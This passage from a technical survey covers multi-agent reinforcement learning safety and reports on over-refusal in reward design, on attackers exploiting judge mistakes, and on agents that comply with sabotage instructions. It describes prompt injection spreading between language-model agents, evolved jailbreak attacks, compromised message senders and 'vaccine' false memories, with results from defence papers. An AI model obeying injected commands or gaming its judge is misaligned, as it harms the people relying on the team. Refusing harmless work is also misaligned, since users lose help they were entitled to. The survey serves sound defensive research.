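In Contractor and colleagues' small network, adding ordinary users lowered the communicating team's return from −3.6 to −18.4. Much of the added penalty came from responding to alerts that the users' harmless activity had set off. Total reward can also hide how much effort a team wastes on false alarms. In Singh and colleagues' standard test, a team of ordinary trained policies carried out 28 recoveries per episode on clean machines and 10 on infected ones, while another team carried out 4 on clean machines and 6 on infected ones.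 Their rewards were almost the same, at −180 and −182.

### Shared errors and stale warnings

Several readers can correct each other's mistakes if they err independently. Suppose three readers, each as accurate as the first, examine every request, and the executor skips the requests that at least two of them flag. The chance that at least two readers misjudge a given request is 2.8%, whether it is malicious or harmless. The team then completes 88% of requests and commits violations on fewer than 0.3%.

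Readers that share one network and receive the same input always give the same answer, so three of them are no better than one, and they are worse than one if the executor mistakes their agreement for independent confirmation. When none of the three flags a request, such an executor would estimate the chance of an attack at about 1 in 6,600, although the real chance is 1 in 82. An executor trained with these readers would learn the real figure, but one trained with independent readers and later given identical copies would underestimate the risk.

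*SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes a method for choosing which language models should answer a query, which penalizes this kind of agreement. The penalty applies when the models' agreement exceeds a set level, and it increases with their similarity. Overall performance fell by 2.5% when some models were removed and by 5.3% when their consensus was disrupted. This is weak evidence about correlated errors, since neither figure isolates the penalty's effect, and the method doesn't use reinforcement learning.

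Warnings also go out of date. Suppose a defender announces that a machine is compromised, and at each later step there is a 10% chance that someone cleans it. After ten steps, there is only a 35% chance that the machine is still compromised, so a teammate that acts on the old warning will probably take a healthy machine out of service. *Co2PO* avoids this by letting agents read only what their teammates wrote at the current step, so a warning disappears unless the sender repeats it.

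CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so a defender that is busy at that moment and soon forgets the alert may never deal with it. Singh and colleagues got their 12% gain by keeping each alert until a defender had run a recovery on the machine. However, this also keeps each false alert until a defender wastes a recovery on it. An expiry time, or a message that withdraws a warning, would reduce that waste.

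### Compromised senders

An attacker that controls the reader can use the executor's trust to harm the team. Suppose the reader stops flagging malicious requests but still flags a tenth of the harmless ones. The executor then executes every malicious request, and violations rise from 1% to 10% of requests. The task return also rises, from 0.82 to 0.91, because the executor skips fewer requests, so a designer who monitored only task completion would see an improvement.

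Healthy teammates can make such an attack even harder to notice. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) describe "cooperative resistance", in which healthy agents adjust their actions to offset the extra safety cost of a compromised teammate. If one robot starts pushing a payload towards a wall, the other two can push back. The payload may still arrive on time without a collision, but the team is less able to absorb another disturbance. Zhu, Jiang and Kong also found that safety can deteriorate badly while task reward stays normal. A designer should therefore monitor safety cost separately, and might also track how often each agent has to correct for another.

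*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when agents communicate over learned links, even harmless training of those links can make the system more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the agents themselves don't change. Attacks on the links increased this effect. Training with adapted rewards could repair compromised links and substantially reduced harmful compliance. A safety test of each agent alone would miss both the fault and the repair, because both are in the links.

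### Redundancy

Adding readers limits the damage one compromised reader can do. The table below assumes that honest readers make errors independently. In each cell, the first figure is the share of requests completed and the second is the share that cause a violation.

| Readers and rule | All honest | One never flags malicious requests | One flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 82%, 1% | 91%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
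| Two readers, skip if either flags | 73%, 0.1% | 74%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| Three readers, skip if two flag | 88%, 0.3% | 89%, 1.9% | 73%, 0.1% |

With two readers and a strict rule, a compromised reader can't push violations above 1%, but it can still stop all work. With three readers and a majority rule, it can't cause frequent violations or stop all work.

In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) extend voting to agents whose messages don't directly recommend an action. They train a policy that receives only k randomly chosen messages at a time. After training, the agent runs this policy once for every possible set of k messages and takes the most common action, or the median if actions are numbers such as speeds.

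With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If an attacker controls two messages, 15 pairs, a majority, contain neither of them. If it controls three, only 10 pairs are uncorrupted and the guarantee no longer holds. Using one message at a time would tolerate three corrupted messages, but the policy could then never combine information from two teammates.

When actions are numbers and most sets are untouched, the median is only guaranteed to lie within the range of actions that the untouched sets recommend. If those sets recommend speeds between 40 and 50, any speed in that range is probably safe. But if some recommend steering left around an obstacle and others recommend steering right, the range also includes driving straight into it.

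In simulated foraging and stock-keeping tasks, Sun and colleagues found that their defended agents earned about as much reward with one or two corrupted messages as with none. Undefended agents did much worse, and under strong attacks they sometimes earned less than agents that had never communicated. Training agents against attackers, a common defence elsewhere, made them no more robust than undefended agents.

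### Weighting messages by trust

A vote discards information that only one teammate has, which may be the information the team needs. In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the voting method on three tasks where five agents depend on each other's messages. It performed poorly even without an attack. Their alternative lets each agent judge every message against its own observations and history. For example, an agent that has already searched a location can discount a message that the target is there.

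The agent starts with a preference score for each action, based on its own observations. Each message raises or lowers these scores by an amount that is multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1, according to the message's estimated reliability. The agent then converts the totals to probabilities. Suppose an executor gives executing a request a score of 1 and skipping it a score of 0, and a warning at full weight subtracts 3 from the score for executing. The warning lowers the probability of executing from 73% to 12% at full weight, but only to 60% at a weight of 0.2.

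To train the reliability estimator, the researchers mixed genuine messages with random and deliberately misleading ones. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have chosen without interference. In tests with four other kinds of attack, this method performed best overall of the four methods compared. An estimator that never misjudged a message did even better, so at least some of the remaining losses came from the trained estimator's mistakes.

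The method works less well when the recipient cannot check the information in a message. In the request example, the executor never sees the contents of a request, so it has nothing to compare with the reader's flag. Its only evidence about the reader's honesty comes from violations detected afterwards. At the honest reader's rate of one violation per 100 requests, the executor would expect two in 200 requests, while a reader that never flagged malicious requests would let through about 20. By basing its trust on that record, the executor could detect a compromised reader fairly quickly, but only after the attacker had succeeded several times.

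## Training teams of language models to resist attacks

An attacker can hide a command in any text that a language model reads, such as a web page, a tool's output or a teammate's message. This is called prompt injection. An agent that obeys the command commits a violation. Copying the command into a summary is also a violation, because the agent's teammates may trust the summary more than the web page. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the spread of injected commands between agents as an open problem and describes most defences in deployed systems as ad hoc. The language-model network defenders described earlier had only prompts to guide them, but other researchers train teams of language models with a reward for both safety and the task.

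### Texts as actions and a model as judge

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP, like any other cooperative team. An agent's observation is its prompt. Its action is a complete response, because treating each token as an action would make episodes very long, and a reward for a single token would carry little information. But there are so many possible responses that a central critic like MAPPO's scales badly, so methods for training teams of language models usually do without one.

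Violations are also harder to record. A simulator can count collisions, but no simple program can reliably recognise harmful text. Designers therefore usually use another language model, the judge, to label each output as safe or unsafe.

Most studies report the attack success rate, but they don't all define it the same way. *INFA-Guard* (2026) measures the share of agents that misbehave, while others measure the share of episodes with a harmful final output. If one of three agents obeys an attack and the other two correct the result, the rate for that episode is 33% by agents and 0% by outputs.

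### The reward in Evo-MARL

In *Evo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chain of three agents that share one network. One agent analyses a problem, one solves it and one checks the answer. In each training episode, the algorithm picks an agent at random and inserts an attack into its response and those of all later agents. The algorithm evolves the attacks by randomly changing attack prompts, combining parts of different ones, and keeping the variants that succeed.

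Choosing victims at random makes sense because the damage depends on the victim's position in the team. In an untrained hierarchical team tested in *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026), attack success rose from 19.5% to 52.8% when the attacker controlled the agent that writes the final answer, but rose much less when the attacker controlled an agent that only analyses the question.

The team in *Evo-MARL* earns +1 if its final output is safe and another +0.5 if it is correct, with corresponding negative rewards for unsafe or incorrect outputs. If the negative rewards are −1 and −0.5, the four possible results earn:

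| Final output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 |
| Safe but useless | 0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1.5 |

An unsafe output lowers the team's reward by 2 and a correct answer raises it by 1, so λ is 2 if task reward is measured in correct answers. A refusal always earns 0.5. Answering earns 0.5 + q − 2u on average, where q is the probability that the answer is correct and u is the probability that it is unsafe. The team should therefore refuse whenever u is more than half of q. For example, a team that solves 48% of its problems should refuse when the chance of an unsafe output exceeds 24%.

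Answering an ordinary problem always earns at least as much as refusing it, so the reward doesn't favour refusing everything as long as the team can tell attacks from ordinary problems. If it can't, and it obeys every attack it doesn't refuse, then refusing everything earns the most once attacks make up more than q/(2 + q) of its requests. That threshold is 19% for the same team.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

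*Evo-MARL* uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of a response with reward R is

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO then updates the policy with PPO's clipping and a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues' version for teams gives every agent the same advantage and subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

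Dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward weights less important than they look. Take a group of four responses in which one is a refusal and the other three all have the same result:

| The other three responses | Their reward | Refusal's reward | Refusal's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.73 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1.5 | 0.5 | +1.73 |

The refusal's reward is 1 lower than the others' in one group and 2 higher in the other, but its advantage has the same size in both. Doubling the weight on safety would not change either advantage. The weights matter only when a group contains a trade-off, such as one between a refusal and a correct but unsafe answer.

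The table also shows how a team can learn to refuse. When all of the team's responses to a prompt are either refusals or unsafe, GRPO strongly reinforces the refusals. Once every response in the group is a refusal, all the advantages are zero and the team learns nothing more from that prompt, even if a safe and correct answer exists.

### Results of Evo-MARL

Pan and colleagues tested teams of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for harmful content, was the judge. The first three columns give attack success rates and the fourth gives accuracy on 100 maths problems.

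| Team | JailBreakV | HarmBench | MultiJail | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 22.6% | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.5B, trained | 17.4% | 48% | 13% | 48% |
| 3B, untrained | 51.7% | 76% | 43% | 57% |
| 3B, trained | 46.5% | 68% | 36% | 60% |
| 7B, untrained | 24.0% | 36% | 44% | 65% |

Training lowered attack success in every case. The largest drop, 21 percentage points, was on HarmBench, where an easily attacked agent writes a response and three others decide in turn whether to agree with it. The gain of five maths problems out of 100 is well within chance variation, so the experiment shows no loss of accuracy but doesn't establish an improvement.

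*Evo-MARL* also reports that the trained 1.5B team was safer than the untrained 7B team on JailBreakV and MultiJail. The untrained 1.5B team was already safer than the untrained 7B team on both, so training doesn't explain that result. A very small model may be worse at producing anything harmful enough for the judge to flag.

### AdvEvo-MARL

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, trained the attackers too. The attackers first learned from about 4,000 examples of how to rewrite a harmful request so that a model accepts it. Attackers and defenders then trained against each other, and each agent had its own network. Defenders received rewards for their own responses as well as for the team's final output, so that an agent wouldn't earn a full reward for an unsafe response that its teammates corrected.

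The weights on safety and task performance changed halfway through training. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, a defender earned:

| Result | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe but useless | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unsafe but correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and useless | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The effective λ therefore fell from 2 to 0.5, and in the second half an unsafe but correct response earned more than a refusal. This change may have stopped the defenders from refusing too much, but *AdvEvo-MARL* reports no run with constant weights for comparison.

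Agents on the same side also share a baseline. A defender's advantage is its own reward minus the mean reward of all n defenders in the episode:

A_k = r_k − (r₁ + … + r_n)/n

If two defenders earn 1.5 and one obeys an attack and earns −1.5, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are 1, 1 and −2, so training corrects the agent that obeyed. But if all three obey, every advantage is zero, and the team learns nothing from its worst failure. Any reward that all the defenders share, including the reward for the final output, cancels out in the same way. Under this formula, the attackers would learn only about formatting, since the rest of their reward depends on the final output. Their attacks did become more varied, so the code probably averages over more than one episode.

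Without the shared baseline, training was less stable and the defenders' responses became 13.3% shorter over the last 50 steps. Pan and colleagues interpret this as overcaution.

### Attack success, contagion and accuracy

The tests used teams of three Qwen2.5 agents, with either 3 or 7 billion parameters, arranged in a chain, a tree or a fully connected group. The attacks gave one agent a malicious personality, inserted harmful text into messages between agents, or altered the user's instructions. Attacks on the trained teams succeeded less than 20% of the time in every test. The paper's summary gives the highest rate for the baselines as 38.33% (23 failures on 60 questions), but the full results include a baseline at 40%.

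The method looks better in a comparison of the highest rates than in a comparison with the strongest baseline. The averages below are for the 7B teams and weight the seven tests per layout equally.

| 7B team | Chain | Tree | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.5% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Each agent checks its input | 13.2% | 22.7% | 22.1% |
| Separate guard agent | 4.8% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
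| AdvEvo-MARL | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.3% |

Training did better than the guard agent in each layout, but the guard alone stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The trained team's advantage is that it needs no extra agent, which an attacker could also target.

A team's final output can be safe even when individual agents behave unsafely. Pan and colleagues also measured the contagion rate, the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in an episode. When an attacker altered messages in the fully connected 7B team working on maths problems, attack success was 3.3% but contagion was 45.2%. Teammates can still correct the answer if the agents only exchange text, but if the agents can send emails or run code, the harm may be done before a teammate intervenes.

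The trained 7B team's task accuracy rose on all three test sets, by up to 3.67%, while the 3B team's fell by at most 3%. The maths set had only 60 questions, so each question accounts for 1.67 percentage points. The defenders had also trained on 4,000 maths problems, unlike the untrained teams they were compared with.

In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of language-model teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a result shows something about teams only if interaction between the agents changes the outcome. *AdvEvo-MARL* provides some evidence of this kind. Against the malicious-personality attack, defenders trained together were 12% more robust than those trained separately. Training against evolving attackers instead of a fixed set of attacks improved robustness to this attack by the same amount, but made little difference against the other two.

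### The security tax

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found that defences can make agents less cooperative. They changed only the agents' prompts and memories, without training the models. Seven agents based on OpenAI models ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. After the agents had begun their normal work, one received a message designed to make the laboratory's robot mix explosive chemicals. The agents could pass the message on, and a run counted as a failure if one of them started the reaction.

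The team tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version:

- An instruction in the prompt tells the agent to beware of suspicious messages. The active version also tells it to stop them from spreading.
- A "vaccine" is a false memory in which the agent once received a malicious request, unrelated to explosives, and refused it. In the active version, it also warned its colleagues.

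Each defence had 36 runs with each of five models, or 180 in total:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Adding a warning to the false memory improved safety by 6.7 points, while telling the agents to act against attacks was barely better than telling them to be careful. GPT-4o-mini depended most on the active defences. It avoided an explosion in half of its runs with either no defence or a passive vaccine, and in 86.1% of runs with an active vaccine.

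To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave agents harmless but unusual instructions partway through their work. Each model received 180 such instructions under each defence. The defences tended to reduce the share of instructions that agents followed, although this trade-off between defence and cooperation appeared only in some models. The test measures willingness to accept odd requests, not how much work the team completed. Some suspicion of odd requests may be reasonable in a laboratory.

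### When safety and usefulness improve together

Pan and colleagues claim in both papers that safety and usefulness can improve together, which is consistent with the security tax. Maths accuracy can rise while agents become more suspicious of unusual requests, and neither paper tested harmless requests that look dangerous. Both also compared trained teams with untrained ones, but measuring how much usefulness is lost to safety training requires a comparison with a team trained on the task reward alone. In Shen's experiment, that comparison revealed a loss of work that a comparison with the untrained model would have hidden.

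Safety and task performance may also improve together, because an agent that obeys an injected command often abandons its real task. *CoDeL* (2026) trained tool-using agents with separate rewards for safety and task progress. Removing either reward made the agents more vulnerable to attacks and less likely to complete tasks under attack. Attack success rose from 4.2% to 23.7% without the safety reward and to 11.9% without the progress reward. Agents completed 40.7% of tasks under attack without the safety reward and 49.2% without the progress reward, compared with 79.3% for a version trained with GRPO on both.

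A conflict is more likely over refusals of harmless requests. A team that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a team is careful or useless. *MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against each other and explicitly penalizes refusals of safe requests, to keep the defender from refusing them all.

### Paying an agent for useful safety advice

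In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured attacks and unnecessary refusals together. Their method, WaltzRL, trains a feedback agent to judge whether a conversation agent's draft reply is unsafe or refuses a harmless request. If the feedback agent finds either fault, it sends written advice, and the conversation agent revises the draft.

The conversation agent has a gated reward: 1 if a reply is safe and doesn't refuse unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's main reward is the change that its advice brings about:

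reward of the revised reply − reward of the draft

The advising model earns 1 if its advice turns a bad draft into a good reply, and loses 1 if the advice spoils a good draft. It receives this reward only if it also labelled the draft correctly. In the request example, a reader with such a reward would gain from a warning that improved the executor's decision and lose from a false alarm that stopped harmless work.

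Both agents were Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look risky.

| System | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| One model trained alone, with a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
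| Two agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter blocked attacks but also blocked more harmless requests, consistent with the security tax. Training a single model improved results on both attacks and harmless requests, and adding a trained adviser improved them further. General ability barely changed, and the adviser stepped in on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

The content of a warning mattered as well as its accuracy. When the conversation agent received the judge's own labels in a standard sentence instead of written advice, it still refused 16.6% of harmless requests. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 720 episodes of a four-player cooking game in which one agent quietly misbehaved. Teams coped best when a single message named the agent responsible and explained what it was doing wrong.

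WaltzRL also includes a rare test of credit assignment. When the feedback agent received the reward of the revised reply instead of the improvement in reward over the draft, attack success rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while refusals fell from 7.6% to 6.7%. For any given draft, the same advice maximises both rewards. But the reward for the revised reply is also high when the draft was already good, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which advice helped.

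### How much weight to give safety

None of these team studies trained the same team with several penalty weights, so the trade-off curve for language-model teams is still unknown. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) comes closest, but it varies a risk budget, which determines which of an agent's steps may proceed, rather than a penalty weight. On all four models tested, a larger budget let the agent complete more tasks but also let more dangerous steps through.

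In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave safety and usefulness equal weight when they trained a single tool-using agent. The agent earns +1 or −1 for each, so a safe but useless response and an unsafe but useful one both earn 0, whereas *Evo-MARL* gives a small reward for useless answers. Refusing an entirely harmful request counts as useful and earns the full 2, so the scheme does not discourage the refusals that the designer wants.

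Their ablations show why attack success shouldn't be the only target. The version with the lowest attack success rate on one safety benchmark, 14.1%, solved 29.1% of tasks in a planning test, while the full method had a rate of 17.8% but solved 43.7%.

### Attacks beyond the training set

A defender can learn to recognise the attacks it trained on without becoming safer against new ones. WaltzRL's training prompts came from the same collections as some of its tests, but attack success also fell from 40.4% to 6.2% on FORTRESS, a set it hadn't trained on. For the model trained alone, attack success on FORTRESS fell only to 22.8%.

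An attacker that adapts to the defender is a harder test. In *AgentSafeEvo*, attacks from the benchmark AgentDojo succeeded 6.2% of the time against the trained agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. The final version of the attacker used in training succeeded 49.8% of the time against this agent, compared with 92.6% against the original model. The same attacker raised attack success against GPT-5, which it had never trained against, from 12.3% to 22.5%. *AgentSafeEvo* leaves teams of agents to future work. The low attack success rates in *AdvEvo-MARL* were measured on prepared attacks and may well be higher against an attacker that keeps adapting.

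### Mistakes by the judge

Suppose the judge misses 20% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A team whose true attack success rate is 1% would then appear to have a rate of 2.8%. During training, random mistakes at these rates would shrink the average difference in reward between safe and unsafe outputs by 22%, effectively reducing λ by the same proportion.

Systematic mistakes are worse because training can exploit them. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) found that an attacker rewarded only by a judge's score learned to provoke responses that the judge rated as harmful but that had little to do with the original harmful request. A defender could similarly learn wording that the judge tends to miss. Testing with a different judge from the one used in training would reveal some of this exploitation.

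Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained pairs of models to debate maths problems and to withstand misleading arguments from an unreliable partner. It is easy to verify whether both models reach the right answer. But this check detects only wrong answers, and a correct answer can still contain something dangerous.

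### Small models and different team designs

The trained teams used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones. Ordinary safety training by a large developer may provide much of this protection. In *AdvEvo-MARL*, a fully connected team of GPT-4o-mini agents with no added defence had an average attack success rate of 0.3%, compared with 6.3% for the trained 7B team. Yet the same model caused an explosion in half of its undefended runs in the chemistry laboratory, so resistance to one set of attacks does not reliably predict resistance to another.

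Larger models won't necessarily make a team safer. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, which tested chains of coding agents, reports that more capable agents comply more readily with instructions to sabotage the work but are also better at correcting it.

A team's design also affects its safety. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* compared 13 team designs on browser, desktop and coding tasks. According to a summary of the study, the same model could refuse a harmful task in one design and carry it out in another, and the safest design in one environment was the riskiest in another. A team trained in a chain should therefore be retested for safety before it is used in any other design.

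## Benchmarks and what their scores measure

Researchers test most of these methods on a few simulated tasks and summarise each team's behaviour in one or two numbers. Which method looks best can depend on the measure they choose. In the *Co2PO* experiments, for example, plain MAPPO had a higher feasible return than MACPO, even though MAPPO ignores safety costs and its final policies broke the speed limit hundreds of times per episode.

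### The velocity and multi-goal tasks

*Safety-Gymnasium* supplies the tasks, and its companion library SafePO supplies the learning methods. In the velocity tasks, each agent moves some of one robot's joints, such as those in one or two of the four-legged Ant's legs. The robot earns more reward the faster it runs, but it incurs a cost of 1 at every step where its speed is above a limit.

The usual cost budget is 25 per episode, so in an episode of 1,000 steps the robot may exceed the speed limit 2.5% of the time. The table shows some of SafePO's results, with return first and cost second.

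| Robot | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two agents | 4,260 / 894 | 2,423 / 0 | 2,169 / 3.4 |
| HalfCheetah, two agents | 5,058 / 976 | 1,751 / 0.3 | 2,470 / 32.1 |
| Hopper, three agents | 2,115 / 565 | 1,002 / 0 | 461 / 25.8 |
| Swimmer, two agents | 40 / 102 | 28 / 60 | −4 / 21 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the budget on seven of the eight velocity tasks, and MACPO met it on four. MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it only on Swimmer, which the paper's table of normalised results omits.

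All the agents in a velocity task move the same body, so speeding is always a violation by the whole robot. The tasks test whether agents can coordinate their joints under a speed limit. They are a weaker test of credit assignment, because no agent has a speed of its own.

In the multi-goal tasks, robots move through a shared space to reach their goals and incur costs for unsafe states or contacts, such as being in a hazard zone. SafePO averages the cost over the agents, so if one of two robots spends 50 steps in a hazard zone and the other spends none, the team's cost is 25, within the budget.

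The *Co2PO* results suggest that these tasks do little to distinguish methods that account for safety from methods that ignore it. On the easiest of the three tasks, every method had a cost of zero, including those that ignore safety. On the two harder ones, every method always exceeded the budget. *Co2PO* describes its return of 10 on the easiest task, against 7.1 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, as a gain in feasible return. But HAPPO, a form of PPO without a safety term, reached 13. Since no method incurred any cost on that task, the comparison shows only how well each method learned it.

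### What each measure counts

During training, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and test each one over several episodes. They then report some of these measures:

- Return is the average task reward per episode.
- Final cost is the average safety cost per episode at the last checkpoint.
- Peak cost is the highest average cost at any checkpoint.
- Violation rate, as *Co2PO* defines it, is the share of test episodes whose cost exceeds the budget. With a budget of 25, an episode with 20 violations doesn't count.
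- Feasible return is the return of a policy whose average cost is within the budget.
- Safe success rate is the share of episodes in which the team completes the task and no violation occurs.

Two hypothetical delivery teams show how much the choice matters. Each has a budget of one collision per episode and runs 100 test episodes. Team A has one collision in each of 50 episodes and none in the rest. Team B has no collisions in 90 episodes and 11 in each of the other ten.

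| Measure | Team A | Team B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return (deliveries per 100 episodes) | 80 | 70 | A |
| Final cost | 0.5 | 1.1 | A |
| Violation rate | 0% | 10% | A |
| Feasible return of the final policy | 80 | Not feasible | A |
| Peak cost during training | 8 | 3 | B |
| Episodes without a collision | 50% | 90% | B |
| Safe success rate | 35% | 65% | B |

Team A is the better choice if damage grows with every collision, but team B is far better if any collision ruins the delivery, even though team B exceeds the budget.

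Feasible return also needs a rule for policies that exceed the budget. *Co2PO* first defines feasible return as the return multiplied by 1 if the policy is within budget and by 0 if it isn't. On Swimmer, MACPO stayed within budget with a return of −4, while MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded it with a return of 28. Their feasible returns would be −4 and 0, so MAPPO-Lagrangian would rank higher despite exceeding the budget. Marking policies that exceed the budget "not feasible" instead of giving them a 0 avoids this.

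The cutoff is also abrupt. MACPO's cost of 25.8 on Hopper fails just as MAPPO's 565 does, although it exceeds the limit of 25 by only 0.8, which could easily be noise. Benchmark designers should therefore publish the return and the cost alongside the feasible return.

### Picking the best checkpoint

For its main results, *Co2PO* uses the highest return at any checkpoint whose measured cost was within budget. Picking the best of many noisy measurements makes a method look better than it is. Suppose 100 checkpoints all have a true return of 1,000, and each test is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 50. The highest measured return will then be about 1,125.

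Unsafe checkpoints can also pass by chance. Suppose a policy's true cost is 27 and its measured cost has a standard error of 3. The policy will appear to meet a budget of 25 about a quarter of the time. If training produces ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%.

The distortion is greatest for methods whose results fluctuate during training, and these may be the baselines. On Ant with two agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian's return was 1,315 at its best compliant checkpoint but 1,038 at the last one. The returns for *Co2PO* were 1,418 and 1,330, so it led by 8% at the best checkpoint and 28% at the last.

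The same rule explains MAPPO's lead over MACPO. Averaged over four velocity tasks, feasible return was 866 for MAPPO and 738 for MACPO, but final cost was 525 for MAPPO and 7 for MACPO. MAPPO's feasible return presumably comes from early checkpoints, before the team had learned to run fast enough to break the limit. An operator could deploy such a checkpoint, but its return is not evidence that MAPPO keeps a team safe.

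A fairer procedure is to choose the checkpoint on one set of test episodes and measure it on another. The researchers should also decide how they will choose it before they see the results.

### One baseline, different settings

Methods with the same name can score very differently in different papers. On Ant with two agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2,423 in the SafePO results and 1,038 at the end of training in *Co2PO*. Plain MAPPO had returns of 4,260 and 1,386, respectively. Different amounts of training probably explain much of the gap, so it isn't fair to compare a new method's result from one paper with a baseline's result from another.

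The published settings for the multiplier don't agree either. *Safety-Gymnasium* lists a starting value of 0.00001 and a step size of 0.78, while *Co2PO* lists a starting value of 0.78 and a step size of 0.00001. One of the two tables may have swapped the labels. With a step size of 0.00001, a team whose cost is 24 below budget would need more than 3,000 updates to bring λ from 0.78 down to zero. The multiplier would then act almost like a fixed penalty weight, which might be why MAPPO-Lagrangian's final costs in *Co2PO* averaged only 1.5 against a budget of 25. A plot of λ over training would show whether it stayed nearly constant.

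### Why separate averages hide joint success

A team can complete many tasks and avoid violations in many episodes, yet rarely do both at once. If it completes a share a of its episodes and avoids violations in a share s, its safe success rate can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, a + s − 1) ≤ safe success rate ≤ min(a, s)

For team A, with a = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the range is 30% to 50%. The range is often wider for weaker teams. In Zheng and colleagues' payload task with one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal in 33.9% of episodes and avoided violations in 33.4%, so its safe success rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 33.4%. The actual rate was 7.0%, below the 11.3% expected if the two outcomes were independent, so episodes that reached the goal were more likely than average to include a violation.

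Nobody can recover the joint rate from the two averages afterwards. The researchers have to record both outcomes for each episode.

### CAGE Challenge 4

The TTCP CAGE working group, part of a technical cooperation programme of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, released CAGE Challenge 4 in February 2024. In this environment, described earlier, five defenders can send each other only eight bits per step. They protect seven zones, three at a headquarters and four in two deployed networks. According to Singh and colleagues, each zone has 4 to 16 machines, and the number changes at random between episodes. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that no defender can enter.

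Simulated users work on the machines throughout each 500-step episode. They need services to stay available, and they sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. Defenders can analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore the machine to an earlier secure state, or block traffic between zones. Restoring a machine takes five steps and temporarily makes its services unavailable, and blocking traffic can cut users off.

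An episode has three phases: planning, mission A and mission B. According to Castro and colleagues, each phase has its own limits on communication between zones, and an active mission isolates certain operational zones. A connection that is legitimate in one phase may therefore need blocking in the next.

### The trade-off built into the CAGE score

All five defenders share one score, which is a weighted sum of penalties. It is usually negative, and closer to zero is better. The team loses points when users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker disrupts the critical service (an "impact" in the challenge's terms). The weights depend on the zone and the phase. In the later phases, the team loses 10 points for an impact and typically 1 to 3 for a user's failed access.

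These weights set the relative importance of security, just as λ does elsewhere. One impact carries the same penalty as ten failed accesses at 1 point each, or just over three at 3 points each. Suppose a defender blocks some traffic and causes 12 failed accesses. At 1 point each, blocking is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 1.2 impacts on average. At 3 points each, it would have to prevent more than 3.6.

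A different price can reverse a ranking. In this invented case, each failed access costs 1 point:

| Team | Impacts | Failed accesses | Score at 10 per impact | Score at 20 per impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 60 | −110 | −160 |
| Y | 2 | 100 | −120 | −140 |

Team X outscores team Y when the penalty for an impact is below 13.3 points, and the ranking reverses above that. The operator of a power station might well choose a penalty above 13.3, and the operator of a web shop a lower one. If researchers published the counts as well as the score, both operators could rank the teams using their own penalties.

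The defenders also cannot control part of the score. Singh and colleagues estimate that the attacker gains about 60 points per episode in the contractor's network. Two teams that score −180 and −120 would then have about 120 and 60 points of avoidable penalties, so the second team incurred about half the avoidable penalties of the first.

### Similar scores from different policies

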